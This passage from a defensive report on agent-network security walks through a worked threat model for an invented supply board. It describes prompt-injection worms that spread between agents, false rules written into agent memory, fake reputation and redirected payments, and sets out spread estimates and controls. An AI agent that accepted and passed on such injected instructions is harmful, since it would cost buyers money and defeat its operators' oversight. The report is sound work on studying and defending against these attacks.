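Revocation withdraws permission from a skill, a key or an agent. It needs to be fast because agents act often. If an operator's software checks a list of revoked skills once a day, an agent with a half-hourly heartbeat may use a revoked skill up to 48 more times. If an agent must renew its credential every hour, the issuer can stop it within about two heartbeats by refusing to renew it. But a failure at the issuer would also stop every honest agent.

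Registries can withdraw a skill but can't necessarily remove it from machines that already have it. OpenClaw also lets users turn off signature checks and sandboxing, according to Deng, Zhang and colleagues, so withdrawing a signature would have no effect on machines where the checks are off.

Yang and colleagues stress that containing an attack doesn't repair its effects. Suppose a malicious skill has copied a password, written a false rule into the memories of three agents, and started a fourth agent with its own access key. Revoking the skill doesn't undo any of this, so someone has to trace what the skill changed, replace the password, cancel the new agent's key, remove the false rule from the memories, and then test whether the agents behave normally. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment, so its cost and success rate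 are harder to estimate.

#### Agents whose operator cannot be found

Most of Moltbook's registered agents have no verified owner, though many are probably inactive. An operator may also give a false name or forget an agent that keeps running on a rented server. If that agent starts spreading malicious text, nobody is available to clean its memory or pay for the damage.

Responsibility for stopping the agent then has to pass to someone who can. The platform can suspend its account, the hosting company can shut down its server, and the model company can cancel its access. But a suspended agent can join another forum, and an agent running an open model on its owner's hardware needs neither a hosting company nor a model company.

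A network can prepare for harmful or forgotten agents more easily before they join. It could let any agent read and post a little, but require a reachable contact or a deposit before the agent may handle money or write to thousands of readers. The deposit could compensate victims, though it would exclude some honest operators who can't afford it. Permissions could also lapse unless the operator renews them every month, which would gradually disable forgotten agents. The argument for these controls is based on who is able to act, not on measured results.

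### Where controls conflict

The hardest conflict is between welcoming newcomers and keeping out false accounts. Suppose 1,000 honest agents and 4,000 false ones apply to join a network each month, and the network can choose between two entry checks:

| Entry check | Honest agents admitted | False agents admitted | False share of newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: passes 95% of honest and 20% of false applicants | 950 | 800 | 46% |
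| Strict: passes 70% of honest and 5% of false applicants | 700 | 200 | 22% |

The strict check keeps out 600 more false accounts than the lenient one, but it also turns away 250 more honest ones. The better choice depends on what a new account can do. The lenient check may be fine if newcomers can only post to a few readers, but if their votes decide what thousands of agents read, even 200 false accounts could be too many. A network can therefore admit new accounts freely and restrict their influence, for example by not counting their votes. This still disadvantages honest newcomers, but less than turning them away.

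A detailed explanation of why a security check blocked a message helps an honest agent, but it can also reveal secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who sees the contents of blocked requests can learn about the private notes behind them. In the same model, revealing only which tool the check had blocked was harmless. An operator could therefore keep the full explanation in a private log and send the other agent only the tool's name.

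A central monitor with access to every message is more likely to detect an attack that spans many agents, but it also collects their secrets in one place and may have the power to disconnect any of them. Yang and colleagues note that broader oversight requires more trust in the overseer. Using one system to flag suspicious agents and requiring a second to approve disconnecting them would limit what an attacker could do by compromising either one, but it would also slow the response to a worm.

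## What does a threat model of an agent network look like, step by step?

Suppose 40 organisations share a message board where their agents buy and sell supplies. The example is invented, as are any figures without a named source. The board has 300 agents. Sixty are purchasing agents that can each place orders of up to $5,000, and the other 240 work for suppliers. All of them read the board every 30 minutes and rate one another after each deal. One company owns the board, but each member organisation runs its own agents.

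*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls this arrangement federated governance. Several organisations follow agreed rules, and none controls the whole system. A threat model of such a board therefore has to record both what each control does and who can apply it.

The board's owner and a few members form a team to write the threat model. MAESTRO's *Quick Reference* has a minimum checklist for simple systems but recommends the full ten-phase process for any system that faces outsiders or acts without human oversight. The board does both, so the team follows the full process and adds its own estimates of spread.

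### The assets

The most obvious asset is the buyers' money. If an attack affects every purchasing agent and each places one order, the exposure is

60 × $5,000 = $300,000

But the $5,000 limit applies per order, not per day. An agent that ordered every time it read the board could place 48 orders a day, and 60 such agents could spend $14.4 million a day.

Buyers also want to protect the highest price they will pay, and suppliers want to protect their stock. Every member depends on its agents' access keys and saved instructions. Accurate ratings are an asset that no single member owns, so the team makes the board's owner responsible for them.

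### Data flows and trust boundaries

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates three powers that a simple diagram of messages can confuse: sending a message, authorising an action and carrying it out. The team gives each its own column:

| Data or request | Who can send it | Who can authorise it | Who carries it out | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post or offer | Any agent | No approval needed | The board publishes it | Board to the reader's context |
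| Rating | Any account | The board's rules | The board updates the score | Account to score |
| Order | A purchasing agent | The buyer's purchasing manager, through a spending limit | The buyer's order system | Agent to order system |
| New bank details | A supplier's agent | The supplier's finance director | The buyer's accounts system | Supplier to buyer |
| Text for memory | Anyone whose text the agent reads | The agent's operator | The agent's software | Today's session to later ones |
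| Edit to a post | The board's staff | The board's owner | The board's database | Staff login to every reader |

Even an official-looking post cannot authorise an order. A purchasing agent that reads "your manager has approved this" has seen only a claim, which may be false or out of date. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, an agent in this position can request the action, seek verification or do nothing. The buyer can make verification easy by letting its agent look up the current limit.

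*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) points out that one attack can cross several boundaries in sequence. A malicious post might pass from the board into an agent's context, then into its memory, and lead the agent to place an order a day later.

Honest agents can also misunderstand one another at a boundary between organisations. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field named "authorised" that means different things in two organisations. On this board, a buyer's agent might mark a quote "authorised" because its manager has approved it, while the supplier's agent treats the quote as a confirmed order.

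### The actors

The team considers four sources of harm:

- **An outsider with many accounts.** Anyone with an email address can register as a supplier, post offers and rate other agents. The outsider can't read private messages or reach a buyer's order system.
- **A compromised member.** This could be a dishonest employee, a thief with a stolen key, or an agent that has accepted malicious text. It has a genuine identity and a good record.
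- **A compromised platform.** Whoever controls the board can change posts, ratings and rankings, and read private messages. They can't place orders as long as each buyer's own system checks them.
- **No attacker.** Agents cause the harm while following their normal instructions.

The actor types in MAESTRO's process are all adversaries, so the team has to add the last entry itself. The risk is plausible. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports a market simulation in which 400 trading agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker involved.

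### Ten threats

| Threat | Actor | Path | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading instruction | Outsider or compromised member | A post makes agents repeat it and order from the attacker | Agents can post and order without approval | Many buyers lose money at once |
| Bought reputation | Outsider | Fake accounts praise a fake supplier | Ratings from new accounts count | Buyers pay for goods that never arrive |
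| Betrayal after small deals | Outsider | A supplier fills small orders, then takes large ones and disappears | Buyers pay in advance, and ratings ignore deal size | Up to $5,000 lost per order |
| Changed bank details | Compromised member | A real supplier's agent announces a new account | Buyers' agents take account numbers from messages | A thief receives payment for real orders |
| False rule in memory | Outsider or compromised member | An agent saves a claim that some supplier needs no checks | Agents can save outside text without review | Bad orders continue after the post has gone |
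| Edited top post | Compromised platform | Someone rewrites a post that every agent reads | One login can edit any post | All 300 agents read the new text within 30 minutes |
| Leaked price limits | Compromised platform | Someone copies private messages | Agents mention their maximum prices | Suppliers charge each buyer its maximum |
| Out-of-date authority | None | A buyer lowers a limit during a negotiation | The agent checked the limit only at the start | A binding order exceeds the limit |
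| Rush orders | None | A rumour of a shortage makes every buyer's agent order extra | Nobody checks the total | Up to $300,000 of unneeded orders in half an hour |
| Rising prices | None | Suppliers' agents learn that rivals match every price cut | Suppliers see one another's prices at once | Buyers overpay, though no supplier agreed to raise prices |

The out-of-date authority comes from an example in Reid and colleagues' framework. A buyer mistakenly authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 and lowers the limit to $10,000 a few days later, but the agent doesn't check the limit again and closes the deal above $10,000. The buyer can't simply cancel the order because another company has already accepted it.

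The team also tags each threat with a code from MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, so members can compare the table with their own records. The spreading instruction fits T12, agent communication poisoning. Rush orders don't closely fit any of OWASP's 15 codes, so a team that started from the codes alone might have missed this threat.

### How far could a malicious post spread?

Suppose a compromised agent's posts reach 25 other agents before the board removes them, and each reader has a 6% chance of accepting the text and passing it on. The reproduction number is

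R = 25 × 0.06 = 1.5

If agents mix at random, an outbreak that takes off reaches about 58% of them, or 175. About 35 of these would be purchasing agents, so one order each would expose $175,000. An attack that starts with one agent would die out by chance about four times in ten.

The board could remove posts sooner, so that only 12 agents read them first. Then

R = 12 × 0.06 = 0.72

and the average attack reaches 1 / (1 − 0.72) = 3.6 agents, including the first. This average hides a wide range. If each victim's number of new victims varies only by chance, about half of attacks stop at the first agent, while about 7% reach more than ten. With a few very widely read agents, more attacks would stop at once, but the largest would be larger.

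The 6% is a guess, so the team repeats the calculation with half and double that figure:

| Chance of acceptance | R with 25 readers | Agents reached | R with 12 readers | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.75 | 4 | 0.36 | 1.6 |
| 6% | 1.5 | 175 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 12% | 3.0 | 282 | 1.44 | 162 |

The table gives the average size of an attack that starts with one agent when R is below 1, and the size of an outbreak that takes off when R is above 1. One agent in five can buy, so each compromised agent exposes an average of $1,000 for one round of orders. At 12%, reducing the number of readers to 12 lowers the exposure only from $282,000 to $162,000.

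An R below 1 also doesn't protect the board from a post that everyone sees. If the attacker's first post reaches all 300 agents and compromises 6% of them, about 18 are compromised directly. Those 18 then spread the attack to others, and with R at 0.72 the total would be about 50.

### Choosing controls

MAESTRO suggests ranking controls by

severity × likelihood × missing protection / cost

To use this, the team scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 4 and cost from 1 to 3. Missing protection counts as 1 if nothing is in place. Using a daily spending cap to defend against instructions that spread between agents scores 4 × 3 × 1 / 1 = 12. Using signed posts to defend against an edited top post scores 4 × 2 × 1 / 3 = 2.7. The scores are judgements, but they give the team a reason to start with the cap.

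| Control | Who applies it | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve any spending above $1,000 a day per agent | Buyers | Spreading instruction, betrayal |
| The order system checks the current limit and takes bank details only from company records | Buyers | Out-of-date authority, changed bank details |
| Posts can't change an agent's standing rules, and a person reviews outside text before it enters memory | All members | Spreading instruction, false rule in memory |
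| At most 12 agents see a new post until the board has checked it | Board's owner | Spreading instruction |
| Only paid deals can produce ratings, and larger deals count for more | Board's owner | Bought reputation, betrayal |
| Members sign their posts, and readers' software checks the signatures | All members | Edited top post |
| Orders become binding after two hours, and the board publishes running totals | Board's owner | Rush orders |

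The delay before orders become binding has to be longer than the time agents take to react. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a fake headline made hundreds of agents sell within one decision cycle, and the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes. On this board, all 60 purchasing agents could respond to a rumour within 30 minutes, so an hourly check of the totals might come too late. A two-hour delay gives people time to see the totals and cancel.

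The controls do little about two threats. Members can keep price limits out of their messages, but the board can't enforce this without reading every message. The board also can't stop suppliers' agents from learning from public prices, though it can watch for prices that rise together.

#### The calculation after controls

The most specific written rule in the AgentWorm tests cut the worm's success by 43%, going by the figures in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. If a similar rule reduced acceptance on the board by the same proportion, the acceptance rate would fall from 6% to about 3.4%. With 12 readers, R would fall to 0.41 and the average attack would reach 1.7 agents.

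Combining the two measures matters more if the 6% was too low. At 12%, the written rule alone leaves R at 1.7, and an outbreak reaches about 210 agents. Limiting readers alone leaves R at 1.44, and an outbreak reaches about 162 agents. Together they bring R down to 0.82, and the average attack reaches 5.5 agents.

Members can save effort by protecting purchasing agents first. For a mixed population, Wu and colleagues count transmission between each pair of groups separately. Suppose suppliers' agents read only posts from purchasing agents, and purchasing agents read only posts from suppliers' agents. With 25 readers and 6% acceptance on both sides, the number of victims multiplies by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 every two rounds. If buyers reduce their own agents' acceptance to 2%, it multiplies by

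(25 × 0.02) × (25 × 0.06) = 0.75

The outbreak now shrinks, although the 240 suppliers' agents are as easy to fool as before. This would not work if suppliers' agents also read one another's posts.

The spending cap doesn't depend on any estimate of R. Even if an attack compromises all 60 purchasing agents, they can spend at most $60,000 a day without approval. For larger orders, the protection depends on buyers checking what they approve. If the agents place 120 larger orders a day and each takes three minutes to check, the buyers need a total of six hours a day for checking. Busy buyers might approve a bad order, especially during an apparent shortage.

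### Recording the remaining risk

Under MAESTRO's process, the team can record each remaining risk as mitigated, accepted, transferred (to an insurer, for example) or deferred until a set date. An accepted or deferred risk needs a named owner, preferably from the business side. The board's owner can't accept a loss on a buyer's behalf, so some risks need a named owner at each buyer.

| Remaining risk | Estimate after controls | Decision and owner | Next review |
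|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious post spreads | 3.6 agents on average, or 1.7 if members adopt the written rule | Accepted by the board's managing director | Three months |
| Deceived agents spend money | Up to $1,000 a day per agent, $60,000 in all | Accepted by each buyer's purchasing director | Three months |
| Someone takes over the board | All private messages exposed | Accepted by the managing director, and by each member for its own messages | One month |
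| A trusted supplier disappears | Up to $5,000 per approved order | Accepted by each buyer's purchasing director | Three months |
| Suppliers' prices rise together | Unknown | Deferred by the managing director while the board collects prices | Six months |

The final version names the people in these roles. A buyer with ten purchasing agents accepts a possible loss of $10,000 a day, but a small firm might prefer a cap of $200 per agent.

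The first row uses 3.6 as its main estimate because the owner can't inspect the software of 40 organisations. When a team can't see the code, MAESTRO treats a control as planned until there is other evidence, such as an outside audit. The same caution applies to the buyers' spending caps.

### Which inputs are guesses?

MAESTRO's *Templates* include a form for assumptions, with spaces for how to check each one and what would follow if it were wrong. The board's most important assumptions are:

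| Input | Status | How to check it | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 purchasing agents with a $5,000 limit | Known | Buyers' records | The maximum loss changes in proportion |
| 25 readers before removal | Guess | Board logs of which agents fetched each post | With 6% acceptance, more than 16 readers puts R above 1 |
| 6% acceptance | Guess | A harmless test | With 12 readers, more than 8.3% puts R above 1 |
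| Written rules cut acceptance by 43% | Borrowed from laboratory tests | The same test with and without the rules | Attacks spread further than planned |
| Random mixing | Simplification | Logs of who reads whom | A few widely read agents could sustain an outbreak |

Published success rates give only a rough idea of the right acceptance figure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 3.2% of all attempts succeeded in the contest that OpenClaw's maintainers cite, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% for the 13 models. But the contest didn't test whether agents passed the text on. Zhang and colleagues' AgentWorm spread in 63% of trials, though under easier conditions than on a busy board. If 63% applied to the board, R would be above 1 with only two readers, and limiting the number of readers would be almost useless.

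#### A harmless test

With every member's consent, the team could run a copy of the board where agents have no money, real passwords or outside connections. The team would publish a post asking readers to include a neutral code word that their operators hadn't requested in their next message. The post wouldn't ask readers to repeat the request, so the test couldn't spread by itself. The share of readers that used the code word would be a first estimate of acceptance.

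If 18 of 300 agents used it, the estimate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 9%. With 12 readers, R would be between about 0.5 and 1.1, so even a test on every agent wouldn't settle whether an outbreak could grow. The true uncertainty is larger because agents that run the same model don't give independent results. The team should repeat the test with different wordings and treat the result as a low estimate, since a real attacker would keep revising a post until it worked.

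Testing each agent separately can't reliably predict how an attack spreads between agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that the members' agreement require everyone to take part in joint tests. The owner of this board could make that a condition of membership.

#### Learning from small incidents

The board can also estimate R from attacks that have already ended. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* does this for diseases, using the sizes of outbreaks that died out. On the board, the team would separate the agents that the attacker's original post compromised from those that caught the instruction from another agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* makes a similar distinction. If original posts compromised five agents over several incidents, and the total number of victims was 18, a simple estimate is

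R = 1 − 5/18 = 0.72

The estimate will be too high if nobody notices the attacks that stop at one agent. It can also be falsely reassuring, because *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* notes that an outbreak may die out by chance even when R is above 1. If R is 1.5, two attacks that each start with one agent would both die out about 17% of the time.

### When to reopen the model

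MAESTRO recommends a review at least every quarter, and sooner after an incident or a major change. For this board, the team uses its calculations to decide which changes can't wait.

**A new model version** may change the board's acceptance rate. In the contest, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. If the board's acceptance rates matched those in the contest, R with 12 readers would range from 0.06 to 1.02. A model company can replace a version without any action by the member, so the agreement should require members to report such changes. The team would then repeat the harmless test.

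**A new tool permission can raise R.** Suppose members let their agents email one another outside the board, and a compromised agent reaches five more readers that way. R rises from 12 × 0.06 = 0.72 to 17 × 0.06 = 1.02, although nothing on the board has changed. Permission to spend more without approval doesn't change R, but it raises the possible loss. Allowing $5,000 orders without a daily cap again would restore the original exposure.

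A new ranking rule may show popular posts to more agents before the board has checked them. The owner should test the rule on old posts first and reopen the threat model if the average number of early readers exceeds 16. At 6% acceptance, that is the most that keeps R below 1. Even if the average is within that limit, one post at the top of the board could still reach every agent.

**Rapid growth in membership.** Suppose the board grows from 300 agents to 900. If it still shows each new post to 12 agents, R stays at 0.72. But if it shows each post to 4% of members, which was 12 agents before the growth, early readers rise to 36 and R to 2.16. An outbreak could then reach about 750 agents. Growth also brings in members with no record, so the team should review the rating rules and spending caps before admitting a large group.
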